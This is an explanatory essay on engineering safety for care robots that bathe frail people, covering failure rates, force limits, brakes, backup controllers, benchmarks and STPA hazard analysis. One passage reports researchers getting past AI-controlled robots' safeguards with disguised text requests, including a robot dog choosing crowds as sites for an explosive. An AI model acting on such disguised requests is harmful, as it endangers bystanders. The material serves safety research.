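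The early stages therefore need protections that don't depend on the robot, such as shallow water and a caregiver in the room. A clean record would then partly reflect the caregiver's work, so the maker should count how often the caregiver had to step in.

A safety case brings all this evidence together in a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the robot can bathe someone who can't sit up at least as safely as a skilled caregiver can, in one model of tub and with a limited depth of water. Narrower claims support it, for example that the arm keeps holding the person for two minutes after the program hangs, and each needs its own tests or calculations. If the owner buys a deeper tub, the argument no longer applies.

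A good safety case also lists what could make it wrong. Salako and Muhammad mention an approach called Assurance 2.0, which deals explicitly with such "defeaters". One defeater for the bath would be that the backup shares a power supply with the main computer. The maker has a financial incentive to overlook such problems, so someone with no stake in sales should look for them.

### Dangerous failures per hour

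Machine builders usually set failure targets per hour rather than per bath. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions, such as limiting an arm's force, from performance level a (lowest) to e (highest). *PL (Performance Level)*, a page by the sensor manufacturer Keyence, lists the range of dangerous failures per hour allowed at each level, based on the standard's 2006 edition. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide by Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), says that the 2023 edition renamed this failure rate without changing it technically.

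With half-hour baths, a million users spend 90 million hours a year in the tub.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 900 to 9,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 270 to 900 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 90 to 270 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 9 to 90 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 to 9 |

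A dangerous failure doesn't always kill. In the fault tree for the bath, a woman who loses her support has a 1 in 20 chance of slipping under without anyone coming in time. At level d, 9 to 90 failures a year would therefore cause between one death every two years and four or five deaths a year. That is far below 180, although the failures would add up in a robot with several such functions.

The table counts only hours in the bath. A circuit can also break while the robot is on its charger, and if nothing detects the fault, the next bath begins without protection. A million robots that are always switched on run for nearly 9 billion hours a year, about 100 times the hours counted in the table. The robot should therefore test its safety functions before each bath, while the user is still in her wheelchair.

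These rates describe random hardware faults. Relays and motor drivers wear out, and by testing thousands of them, engineers can predict how many will fail per hour, though not which ones. Software doesn't wear out, and as Butler and Finelli explain, its faults are present from the beginning and cause errors when particular inputs arrive. A program that mistakes foam for a shoulder will do so whenever the foam looks the same. These errors may seem random because nobody can predict when the foam will look that way, but engineers can't look up their rate in a parts catalog.

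Under the standard, software is therefore judged mainly by how it was developed. DGUV describes a process in which developers write down what the safety software must do, then review and test their work at each stage. They also need a plan for preventing mistakes in the specification, the code and later changes. Higher performance levels require stricter measures. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a German handbook on the standard, covers both this process and the reliability of components. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating hourly failure rates, leaves out the software requirements.

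Careful development makes serious mistakes less likely, but nobody can use the number of code reviews to calculate deaths per million baths. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can claim only relatively modest software reliability on scientific grounds. The gap is even bigger for learned software, since the standard's software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, as DGUV notes. A care robot might have a "level d" label because of an excellent force limiter, but a buyer could not use that label to judge the learned policy that locates her face.

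### Ten years for every nine

Rodney Brooks, who cofounded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that a robot technology needs more than ten years of steady improvement after the first laboratory demonstrations before it works 99.9% of the time. He adds that each further nine takes another ten years. By this rule of thumb, which Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes, a robot would reach 99.99% after twenty years and one failure in a million after forty.

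Brooks bases the rule on almost five decades of building robots and offers no data for it. The rule does fit some histories, such as that of robot mapping. A 1986 paper made mapping halfway practical, but Brooks says mapping with cameras became practical at large scale only recently, thanks to cheap graphics chips. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, reports that his company's warehouse robots can now locate themselves to within five centimeters, ten times a second.

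Self-driving cars took about as long. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo now carries passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, but people still help remotely when a car gets stuck. Whether that counts as success depends partly on the definition, and Brooks has a reason to use a strict one because he has been predicting slow progress since 2018. He also sells wheeled robots to warehouses, so he isn't a neutral judge of humanoids.

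Recent progress gives some reason to doubt Brooks's view. In mid-2026 he complained that humanoid companies film their robots in "homes" that are really movie sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure's September test took place in real homes, but its robots finished about half their chores, so the results are weak evidence about a rule that mostly concerns what happens after 99.9% reliability. DYNA's napkin-folding robot comes much closer to 99.9%, but only with identical napkins.

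Each additional nine of reliability is harder to achieve than the last because when failures become ten times rarer, finding the next one takes ten times as many attempts. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which programmers removed one bug after another from a program. After the second fix, the program failed on about 11% of inputs, and after the sixth, on less than 0.1%. On average, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so the next bug took about four times as long to appear.

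That arithmetic doesn't mean a nine has to take ten years. If the number of robots also grows tenfold, the rarer failures turn up as quickly as before. A maker that collects failures from a million laundry robots could gain a nine in much less than a decade, so Brooks's rule is a reasonable guess for small fleets but doubtful for large ones. Learning this way is much more dangerous with bathing robots, though, because the failures would include people slipping underwater rather than crumpled shirts.

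Brooks thinks the ten years haven't begun for physical care. He wrote in 2026 that nobody has solidly demonstrated a robot that can do even one of the main tasks, such as helping an older person out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet. By "solid" he means that it works again and again. RABBIT's bed bath for a forearm comes close, but it doesn't hold anyone up. The woman in the bath needs a robot that can touch her and let her brace against it, and Brooks's 2025 slides list both among the abilities that current thinking about humanoids leaves out.

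The forty-year estimate is for a robot that almost never fails, but she needs one that almost never fails dangerously. At 99.9% reliability, a million users would have 180,000 failed baths a year. If the robot keeps its user safe in 999 of every 1,000 failures, for example by refusing to start or by holding her up while the tub drains, 180 of those failures would be dangerous, or one per million baths. The robot would reach that rate without the wait that Brooks's rule predicts for three more nines of reliability.

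## What must each part of the robot do when something goes wrong?

To keep its user safe in 999 of every 1,000 failures, a robot needs a planned response to each kind of fault, from a motor that loses power to a neural network that mistakes foam for a shoulder. It makes sense to start with the motors and work up to the AI, because even a perfect AI can't hold a bather up with a slack arm, while good brakes can protect her when the AI makes a bad decision.

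### How hard a robot may push

The most obvious fault in an arm is pushing too hard. A compliant arm, which gives way when something pushes back, limits the damage. Springs, padding and light limbs make an arm compliant whatever the software does. Many robots instead measure the force at each joint and tell the motors to yield. Engineers can adjust this method for each task, but it fails if the program hangs or the force sensor breaks.

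An arm that yields is dangerous in a bath. The water carries most of the woman's weight, so the arm under her shoulders might need only about 60 newtons, the weight of six liters of water, to keep her head up. Suppose the designer limits the arm to 100 newtons so that it can't bruise her. If she leans on it with 120 newtons to push herself upright, the arm gives way and she goes under. A supporting arm therefore needs a minimum force as well as a maximum, and ideally a solid stop that keeps it from sinking to the waterline.

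To limit how hard a robot can press on someone, designers usually start with the limits for collaborative robots, which work beside people in factories without a fence. A technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, lists limits for 29 places on the body. A robot that touches someone by accident may press only until the contact begins to hurt. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes how researchers obtained some of the figures by pressing on 100 volunteers, who pushed a button when they began to feel pain.

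Pain is a sensible limit for factory workers because researchers can't ethically injure volunteers to find out where injury starts, and in healthy adults pain normally comes first. Early experiments suggest that bruising or swelling takes about three times as much force as pain, which leaves a comfortable margin.

But the volunteers were healthy adults of working age, and nobody knows how much of that margin an 85-year-old still has. Her bones may be brittle. If diabetes has damaged her nerves, she may feel nothing until her skin breaks, and if she has dementia, she may feel pain without being able to say so. When researchers later measured how hard a blunt object can hit people before it hurts, doctors ruled out tests on the side of the neck because of the nerves there. The proposed limits for the neck are therefore estimates based on the temple, even though a robot that supports a bather's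 head is likely to touch her neck.

Old skin often tears when something rubs or pulls it sideways, so pressing is also the wrong test for it. Wounds International's *Prevention and Management of Skin Tears in Aged Skin* (2025) reports strong evidence that skin tears are more common than pressure injuries, or bedsores. Skin tears are painful, and patients who have them tend to stay in the hospital longer.

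The existing limits for sideways force may not prevent skin injuries. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* traces them to research on friction blisters, including experiments that rubbed pig skin with a steel plate. The limit is about 40–45 kilopascals for three minutes, falling to 25–30 for 23 minutes. At 25 kilopascals, a pad of 100 square centimeters could pull sideways on the skin with 250 newtons, more than 12 times the limit that Erickson and colleagues set for their washcloth robot. The review warns that human skin may react differently. A limit that prevents blisters also may not prevent tears, particularly in skin softened by a long soak.

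Factory limits also assume that contact is a mistake. *Research status of elderly-care robots and safe human-robot interaction methods* describes how robots can avoid collisions by moving slowly, keeping their distance or staying out of set zones. A bathing robot can still move slowly, but it can't keep its distance. Prather and Keller (2025) note that holding people, for example to help them out of bed, is beyond the current standard for collaborative robots (*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE).

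Until someone measures safe limits for frail people, makers should stay far below the factory values, and a nurse should check the person's skin after the first few washes. Low force is enough for wiping but often not for lifting, because the force that holds a person up can't be smaller than the weight it carries. The only way to make lifting gentler is to spread that force over more of the body, as a sling does.

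### Brakes for a power cut

A power cut is easier to deal with than excessive force. In many robot arms, a spring clamps a brake onto the joint, and electricity holds the brake open. If the power fails, the spring closes the brake, just as a spring can open the drain. If this took 50 milliseconds, the arm would drop only a little over a centimeter, even in free fall.

But the brakes shouldn't all do the same thing. The joints that carry the bather's shoulders should lock, but a gripper around her wrist should open, because she may need that hand to grab the rail. The right choice for a joint may also depend on the task.

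A brake can also wear out without anyone noticing, because the motors normally hold the arm. The robot can test the brake before each bath by closing it and pushing against it with the motor. The brake also needs a manual release, so that a daughter who finds her mother under a locked arm can free her without waiting for a technician.

### Humanoids that fall when switched off

Brakes don't keep a two-legged robot upright, because its feet are small and its weight is high up. It has to keep making small corrections to stay balanced, even when it seems to be standing still. ISO's draft standard for such machines in industry calls this "actively controlled stability", meaning that the robot needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to MIT Technology Review, the IEEE study group considers stability the main safety problem of humanoids.

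An ordinary emergency stop is a red button that cuts the power. A factory arm then stays where it is, but a humanoid may fall, which makes the button dangerous. Tech Briefs reports that Melonee Wise, speaking as chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said the industry didn't even have the basic red button.

Prather and Keller's report gives the average humanoid's height as 163 centimeters and its weight as 66 kilograms. It warns that after a catastrophic failure, such a robot may trap a pet, a toddler or an older person underneath. All but two of the makers cover their robots in metal, carbon fiber or hard plastic. If the robot's center of gravity drops by 80 centimeters as it topples, the energy of the fall is:

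```
energy = mass × gravity × drop
       = 66 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.8 m
       ≈ 520 joules
```

That equals the energy of a five-kilogram sack of potatoes dropped from more than ten meters.

The fall may be worse than this figure suggests. Brooks explained in 2025 that when a humanoid stumbles, its motors pump a lot of energy into its legs to recover. If the robot stays upright, its legs pass that energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds, but if it falls, they swing freely and hit whatever is in the way. He advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot.

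Brooks points out that size makes a great difference, so the danger may seem exaggerated to people who have stood next to a small humanoid. If a robot doubles in height and keeps its proportions, its width and depth double too, so its mass grows eightfold. He reckons the motors then have to supply eight times as much energy. In a fall, the robot's center of gravity also drops twice as far, which adds another factor of two.

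| Height | Mass | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 82 cm | 8 kg | 32 joules |
| 122 cm | 28 kg | 160 joules |
| 163 cm | 66 kg | 520 joules |

The calculation assumes that makers enlarge the same design, but they don't have to. A 30-kilogram humanoid of average height would fall with about 240 joules of energy, less than half as much as a 66-kilogram one, and a soft cover would spread the blow. A commenter who seems to speak for Agility replied to Brooks that a robot safe enough to work beside people in factories was 24 months away, and called that estimate conservative. Even if Agility manages it, a woman in a bathtub can't jump aside when a robot starts to topple, as a factory worker can.

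The best protection for a humanoid is to sit or kneel before it switches off. Its motors, sensors and software must keep working for the second or two this takes, so even its emergency stop has to be fail-operational. The robot also needs a reserve battery, and sitting or kneeling won't help if the fault is a broken knee or a foot that slips on wet tiles. A robot with a wide base on wheels is much safer, and an arm bolted to the bathroom wall is safer still.

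### Wrong readings and late commands

Sensors break, drift and get wet. The usual protection is redundancy, which means having more than one of each. If two sensors disagree, something is wrong, but the robot can't tell which sensor is right. With three, it can follow the majority.

Suppose several sensors check whether water is about to reach the bather's mouth. Each misses the danger 1 time in 100 and raises a false alarm in 1 bath in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated.

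| Rule for acting | Dangers missed | Baths with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two sensors, either one is enough | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

A robot bathing someone should act if either of its two sensors gives a warning. This misses the fewest dangers, and a false alarm only means raising the bather's shoulders and draining some water. An airbag designer might require two sensors to agree, because an airbag that goes off by mistake on the highway can cause a crash. The figures leave out common-cause failures, in which one problem disables both sensors, so the second sensor should work differently from the first, for example by detecting water on a strip along the headrest.

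Control software can also give the right command too late. If an arm moves at 20 centimeters a second and the command to stop arrives 100 milliseconds late, the arm travels two centimeters too far. Engineers therefore set a deadline for each command and treat a late command as a wrong one. They also make the computer run the arm's control program before less urgent jobs, such as uploading a video or checking for updates. Average response time is a poor way to judge a control program, because one that usually responds in two milliseconds but occasionally takes half a second is worse than one that always takes five milliseconds.

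A watchdog timer detects when a program has stopped. It is a small circuit that counts down, perhaps from 30 milliseconds, and the control program must reset it before it reaches zero. If the program hangs, it misses the reset, and the watchdog triggers a response chosen by the designer. In most electronics, that response is to restart the computer. A restart would take too long for the woman in the bath, so the watchdog must transfer control of the arm to a system that is already running.

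A program can keep resetting the watchdog while other parts of it malfunction. If one part of the software sends the reset signal and another controls the arm, the part controlling the arm can hang while the resets continue. A better design sends the reset only after every essential part reports that it has finished its work, including taking a fresh reading from each sensor. Even then, the watchdog only checks that the program is running on time, so it would not react if the program lowered a woman's head into the water while running on schedule.

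### Care-O-bot's unprotected arm

Care-O-bot 4, a wheeled assistant robot, shows how good protections can cover the wrong part of a machine. Menon and Holthaus describe its hardware in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?* Three laser scanners in the base detect obstacles all around the robot at ankle height. The scanners report to a safety controller, a separate industrial computer that doesn't depend on the robot's main software. Two switches, one in the base and one in the torso, can cut the motors' driving force. The scanners, emergency buttons on the front and back, and a wireless stop can each trigger these switches.

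These protections against running someone over are thorough, but the arm joint has no sensors, so nothing prevents the arm from crushing someone there. Menon and Holthaus conclude that the robot needs constant monitoring whenever it uses its arms around people. They also warn that a failure could leave an arm stuck in an unpredictable position and spill hot liquid from a tray onto the user.

Constant monitoring is fine in a laboratory, but at home it removes most of the robot's benefit, because a relative who has to watch every movement of the arm could often do the job herself. She might also press the stop button too late.

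The ankle-height scanners would be no better at protecting a bather, because they would detect the side of the tub but not the woman inside it. The robot would also have to get so close to the tub to reach her that a scanner set to stop it near obstacles would stop it every time. The designer would have to switch off that protection during the bath, when the robot uses its arms most. So a robot for physical assistance needs most of its sensing in its arms and hands.

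### A simple backup for a complicated program

The software that washes someone is too complicated for anyone to prove that it will never make a mistake, so engineers can add a second, much simpler program that does only what safety requires. A monitor compares the robot's state with a few fixed limits. The complicated program controls the robot until it gets close to a limit, and then the simple program takes over. Aircraft researchers developed this design decades ago, and it is often called a Simplex architecture.

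For a laundry robot, the simple program could be a single command to stop. Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes a Chinese humanoid standard that works this way. A robot that loses contact with its control system or meets an unfamiliar situation must go to a safe state by freezing or slowly lowering its arms. This is much better than moving uncontrollably, but a robot that lowers its arms while holding a woman in the bath could drown her.

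Her backup has to be fail-operational. It could run on a separate computer with its own battery, and its whole logic might fit on an index card:

```
Check every 10 milliseconds.

The backup system must take over if the main program misses three signals in a row, the person's mouth is less than 6 cm above the water, the sensors can't locate her mouth, or the load on the arm is below 30 or above 150 newtons.

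After taking over:
  1. Open the drain, shut the taps, sound the alarm.
  2. If her mouth is too low or can't be located,
     raise her shoulders slowly, by 10 cm at most.
  3. Otherwise hold the arm still.
  4. If the motors don't respond, lock the brakes.
  5. Keep holding until the tub is empty
     and a person presses the release button.
```

The numbers in this example are invented, but a designer could work out real ones. Suppose the arm's hardware can't move faster than 10 centimeters a second, and the main program starts lowering her by mistake. The monitor takes 30 milliseconds to confirm the problem, the handover takes 20, and the brakes take 50. In those 100 milliseconds she sinks by up to one centimeter. The sensors may be off by two centimeters, and ripples may add another two. So the backup must take over while her mouth is at least five centimeters above the water, and setting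 the limit at six would add a small safety margin.

If the arm could move at a meter a second, she would sink ten centimeters before the brakes closed, and the limit would have to be at least 14 centimeters. Her mouth may be only 12 centimeters above the water in a normal bath, so the backup would take over every time. A slow motor keeps the limit small enough for the backup to be usable.

A load below 30 newtons suggests that she has slid off the arm, and one above 150 suggests that she is stuck or struggling. Either guess could be wrong, but the response is mild enough to do little harm if it is. If the backup takes over needlessly in 1 bath in 100, about two of her baths a year will end cold. At 1 in 10, 18 will, and somebody will probably look for a way to disable it.

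The backup also never automatically returns control to the main program, because a program that hangs, restarts and hangs again could regain control of the arm just long enough to drop her.

Lifting and holding her takes very little energy. Raising a load of 100 newtons by ten centimeters takes 10 joules. If the motors then use 100 watts to hold her for the two minutes the water takes to fall, they use about 3.3 watt-hours, roughly a quarter of what a phone battery stores. The brakes can hold her for longer without power.

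Such a program is short enough to check completely. Its four true-or-false conditions make 16 combinations, and engineers can test every one in every phase of the takeover. They can also prove mathematically that the arm will never go below a certain height, provided the motors, brakes and sensors behave as assumed. Nobody can check a neural network that takes in millions of pixels this thoroughly.

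The backup depends on knowing how high her mouth is above the water, and this measurement is its weakest part. The arm's joint angles and the water level give the height of her shoulders quite reliably, but her head can roll forward while her shoulders stay put. A camera could find her face, but the software for that is also a neural network, so a mistake in it would disable the protection meant to catch such mistakes. A headrest with side supports and a water-sensing strip would be cruder but more reliable.

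A failure of the main program is hardest to handle while the robot is lifting a person over the rim of the tub. Draining the tub won't help at that point, and there is no seat beneath the person. The robot can safely hold them still for a few minutes at most, and it can safely lower them in only one direction. A ceiling hoist with a sling makes the lift much less dangerous because a locked screw can hold the person up until help arrives.

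### When the AI meets something unfamiliar

A learned policy may not reveal distribution shift by itself, but engineers can detect it in several ways. They can measure how much the current picture differs from the training pictures. They can train five networks separately and check whether the networks propose the same movement. Or they can have the software predict the next sensor readings and raise an alarm if the prediction is badly wrong.

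Each method uses unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, so it may flag a new shampoo bottle and miss a person fainting. If all five networks were trained on the same recordings of healthy volunteers, they may also all output the same wrong movement.

Even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous situations and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of its checks. If it checks once a minute during a 20-minute bath, it will raise a false alarm in 18% of baths, or about 33 times a year for someone who bathes every other day. If a real danger arises in 1 bath in 1,000, there will be nearly 200 false alarms for every real one. Such a detector is useful for deciding when the robot should slow down, but not when it should wake a relative.

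The robot can also ask for help. The best time is before the bath, when the person is still in her wheelchair and can wait safely. Once she is in the water, asking a remote operator helps only if the robot's arm can keep holding her until the operator answers.

Asking a human too often is also a failure. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tested 16 AI models on whether they choose the right kind of response, identify the risk and propose a next action that would work. Models that recognized a risk correctly did not always propose a feasible way to handle it. After something had already gone wrong, the models had trouble working out the cause and choosing a remedy. According to the study, a model's overall score can improve while the model loses appropriate autonomy, so knowing when to hand over to a human needs to be trained and tested separately.

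The woman in the bath needs a robot that can handle a risk as well as recognize it. A robot that announces "she is slipping" and then tries to fetch a towel has recognized the risk but done nothing to help her.

### Testing whether robots hold back

Many household robots now use vision-language-action models, which are learned policies that follow instructions given in words. Some also have a language-model planner, which breaks a request such as "help her wash" into steps. It is hard to test whether either acts safely, because inability can look like caution. If a robot doesn't pour boiling water over someone's hand, it may have recognized the hand, or it may be unable to lift the kettle.

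*HazardArena* (2026) separates these explanations by testing policies in pairs of scenes that have the same layout and require the same movement, but the action is safe in only one. A robot that completes the action in both scenes has the skill but fails to hold back when the action is unsafe. This failure is a reasonable concern because developers train these models mainly to imitate movements, and demonstrations of pouring water include few examples of someone deciding not to pour.

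*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tested eight such models on physical safety and two general-purpose AI models on reasoning about hazards. Its software generates many variations of each dangerous scene, so a model can't pass by memorizing one arrangement. The study reports a tension between generalization and safety, and a home care robot needs both.

Another approach is to have one AI watch another. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text, detect unsafe actions by household robots as they happen. Earlier tests often used still images or text, which leave out timing. The researchers also built a monitor that combines quick checks with slower, more careful ones. They report that it balances speed and accuracy better than other methods, but they also found serious bottlenecks in current models.

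A monitor's speed matters as much as its accuracy. The fastest model in ElMallah and colleagues' simulated house took five seconds. A monitor that slow could stop a robot from putting a towel on a stove, but it couldn't stop a robot arm from letting go of a bather.

These are mostly tests of whether robots recognize danger in household scenes. A good score wouldn't show that a robot can wash a frail person safely, but a bad score would be a strong reason not to let it try.

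### Harmful and harmless-sounding instructions

Chatbot makers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and robot makers inherit this training when they use the same models, but it doesn't transfer well to robots. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes experiments in which he and his colleagues used only text to get a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things. The robots rejected openly malicious commands, but their safeguards failed when the researchers disguised the request. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to put an explosive.

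In home care, a dangerous request is more likely to be innocent than malicious. A man with dementia might ask for hotter water because he feels cold, or tell the robot to leave while he is still in the tub. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), from the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, the engineer George Pappas says that robots need to recognize when a reasonable request becomes dangerous because of what is in the room. For example, a robot can pour hot water into a mug but must not pour it onto someone's hand.

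A list of forbidden commands can't capture this distinction, because the command is the same in both cases. For some requests, though, the robot doesn't need to understand the context. If a mixing valve limits the tap to 43°C, neither the man nor a hacker can get hotter water from it by asking the robot.

### Should safety depend on the AI being right?

Barez argues that a robot shouldn't rely on a chatbot's logic to decide whether it is safe to swing a heavy arm near someone's face. He wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the arms can't enter.

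This is the right answer for robots that carry laundry, but his two examples don't work as they stand for physical assistance. A robot can't wash a face from outside a no-go zone, and an emergency brake that stops the arm may leave the woman to drown. A deeper problem is that fixed rules depend on measurements such as height, force and temperature, and some dangers don't show up in any of these until late. For example, a woman who has fainted may press on the arm with the same force as before.

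Alexander Robey, first author on the *Science Robotics* paper that GRASP Lab's article presents, says robots could once simply shut down when they hit a preset limit, because engineers could foresee most of the risks. Engineers can't do that for homes, which is the argument for an AI that understands context. The paper recommends three things: explicit written rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes information about safety. These measures should help, but the rules and the training still rely on the AI to apply them correctly, and the tests above suggest that it often won't.

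The two positions are compatible, and Barez is a coauthor of the paper. A robot can use both kinds of protection if the AI can make it more cautious than the fixed limits require, but never less. If the AI detects signs that the bather has fainted, it may raise her shoulders, open the drain and call her daughter. If it detects no problem, it still can't lower her mouth to within six centimeters of the water, because the backup will take over. A false alarm causes a cold bath or a needless phone call. If the AI misses a faint, she is no worse off than with the fixed limits alone.

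This arrangement requires that one direction is clearly safer, as it is for water temperature, water depth and the speed of the arm. During a seizure, both holding the arm rigid and letting it yield are dangerous. A rigid arm could injure a woman whose body is jerking against it, while a yielding one could let her face go under. The backup's rule for loads above 150 newtons would hold the arm still, which is probably safer in deep water but could still hurt her badly. An AI that recognized the seizure might do better by letting the arm move with her while keeping her head up, but if it mistook an attempt to sit up for a seizure, it would loosen its support just when she needed it. Someone who is prone to seizures needs a person beside the tub, however capable the robot is.

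## Why can a robot built from sound parts still be dangerous?

A robot that bathes people can have good brakes, a well-tested backup and a collision sensor that always detects people, and still drown someone. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that accidents often happen when every part works as specified but the parts interact in a way nobody planned for.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a harmless example from the coast of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an antitheft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and nobody could drive the cars ashore. Although the ferries and the devices had all worked correctly, the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

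The Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. These signals were normal, but the software requirements didn't mention them, so the software treated them as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface.

A 2012 landing in Moscow resembles the bath case more closely, because a safeguard against one danger blocked the action that would have prevented another. An airliner's thrust reversers slow it down on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until it detects a landing. A Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels didn't register its weight, and the reversers stayed blocked. The pilots, expecting the reversers to work, raised the engine power, which pushed the plane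 forward. It eventually hit a highway embankment.

The lander's software was defective in the everyday sense, but it would have passed any test based on its requirements. In a 2020 column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." Her claim is probably too strong for home robots, because their programs can also hang and their learned policies have no written requirements for most of what they do.

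### A child walks into the bathroom

A woman who can't sit up is lying in deep bathwater with one robot arm under her shoulders. Her four-year-old grandson runs in and leans over the rim of the tub to show her a toy car. The only job of the robot's collision function is to cut power to the arms' motors and close the brakes if anyone except the bather comes within 50 centimeters. It detects the boy and stops both arms within a tenth of a second.

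The woman turns toward him. Until now the arm has followed her small movements, but it is now locked, so she slides off it sideways and her mouth goes under the water. The robot's simple backup program detects this, opens the drain, sounds the alarm and commands the arm to raise her shoulders. The arm doesn't move, because the boy is still there and the collision function is blocking the motors. If the motors don't respond, the backup program then locks the brakes, but they are already locked.

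The drain lowers the water by only about five centimeters a minute, so if her mouth is more than five centimeters below the surface, she may be unconscious before the water drops below it.

The collision function, the backup, the brakes and the drain have all worked as specified. One team may have tested the collision function with a child-sized dummy next to an empty tub, and another may have tested the backup with a weighted dummy in the water and nobody beside the tub. Both teams would have reported perfect results. A fault tree that covered only frozen programs and broken sensors would also have missed this accident.

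### Finding the missing rule

Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. The analyst asks not only which parts might break, but also which commands could be dangerous and under what circumstances.

The first step is to list the losses to prevent, which in the bathroom are the death or injury of the bather and the injury of anyone else. The second is to list the hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard more narrowly than most people do, as a state of the whole system that designers want to prevent because it will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Deep water doesn't count, since this bath is meant to have it. The hazards are that the bather's mouth is underwater, or that a moving arm presses on somebody hard enough to injure them. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint: the bather's mouth must stay above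 the water, and no arm may press that hard.

The second step is to map which controllers command which parts, and what information they get back. Here the main program, the backup and the collision function all command the same arm. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers that share a part like this may rely on wrong assumptions about one another.

In the third step, the analyst goes through every command and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe.

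| How the command is unsafe | "Stop the arm" | "Raise her shoulders" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The arm is about to hit the boy | Her mouth is nearing the water |
| Something gives it | The arm is holding her up in deep water | The boy's hand is between the arm and a grab rail |
| It comes at the wrong time | The arm has already hit the boy | She has already inhaled water |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The boy has left, but the arm is still locked | The arm stops before her mouth is clear |

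The fourth step is to ask why a controller would give an unsafe command. The reason is often a fault in its process model, the information it holds about what it controls. Thomas (2024) explains in *STPA Introduction* that the process model in the Mars lander's computer indicated that the spacecraft had landed while it was still in the air. The collision function's process model contains the positions of the arms and the people but not what the arms are carrying, so the function treats an arm holding a woman the same as an arm holding a sponge.

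The analysis reveals a constraint that nobody wrote down. While an arm is supporting a person in deep water, no other function may prevent it from raising her. To keep the boy safe as well, that arm must move slowly, be softly padded and leave no gap that could trap his fingers. The other arm can still freeze. He might bruise his hand, which is much less serious than a drowning.

A bolt on the bathroom door would keep out rescuers as well as the boy. A switch on the door would be better because it would let the robot raise the woman a few centimeters as soon as the door opened, before the boy reached the tub.

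Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021) argues that uncertainty about human behavior makes it hard for STPA, or an older method called HAZOP, to cover every safety problem of an assistive robot.

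Thomas says the four kinds of unsafe command can be proved to cover every possibility, but this only means that every unsafe command has a place in the table. An analyst who never thinks of a child can still miss the commands that would endanger one. STPA also considers the worst case without calculating how likely it is, so a maker with a long list of unsafe commands still needs a fault tree, or something like it, to decide which to deal with first.

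### The rest of the system

A bathing robot also depends on equipment and people outside its maker's control. Each can work properly and still contribute to an accident.

If the cold water supply fails, a thermostatic mixing valve may correctly shut off the hot water too, to prevent scalding. The robot then keeps the woman it is bathing sitting wet in a half-empty tub while its program waits for warm water to rinse her. A time limit on each step of the bath would prevent this.

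A ceiling hoist and a care robot can injure a patient if they work at the same time. Suppose the hoist lifts her at a steady speed while the robot follows its last instruction and holds her wrist still. Each machine stays within its own force limits, but together they pull on her shoulder, which a stroke may have weakened. The hoist shouldn't start until the robot signals that it has released her.

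A home router that restarts to install a security update is working as it should, but if it restarts just as the robot tries to call its user's daughter, the call doesn't go through.

Remote operators are most dangerous when they hand control back to the robot. Suppose an operator has been steering the arm that supports a woman during a difficult rinse. He has been instructed to disconnect when his screen shows that the robot's own program is ready, but the program takes over only after he presses a button to confirm. Even though he and the program both follow their instructions, nothing steers the arm for several seconds while she is on it. It would be safer for the operator to stay in control until the program signals that it is carrying her weight.

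A software update can improve one part and make the whole system more dangerous. Suppose a new version of the collision function detects children at two meters instead of 50 centimeters, and stops the arms at that distance. This is an improvement for a laundry robot, but during a bath the arms now freeze whenever a child stands near the door, which happens far more often than a child leaning over the tub. An engineer who looked only at the detection scores would approve the update, so the maker needs to test the whole bath again with a child-sized dummy in the room.

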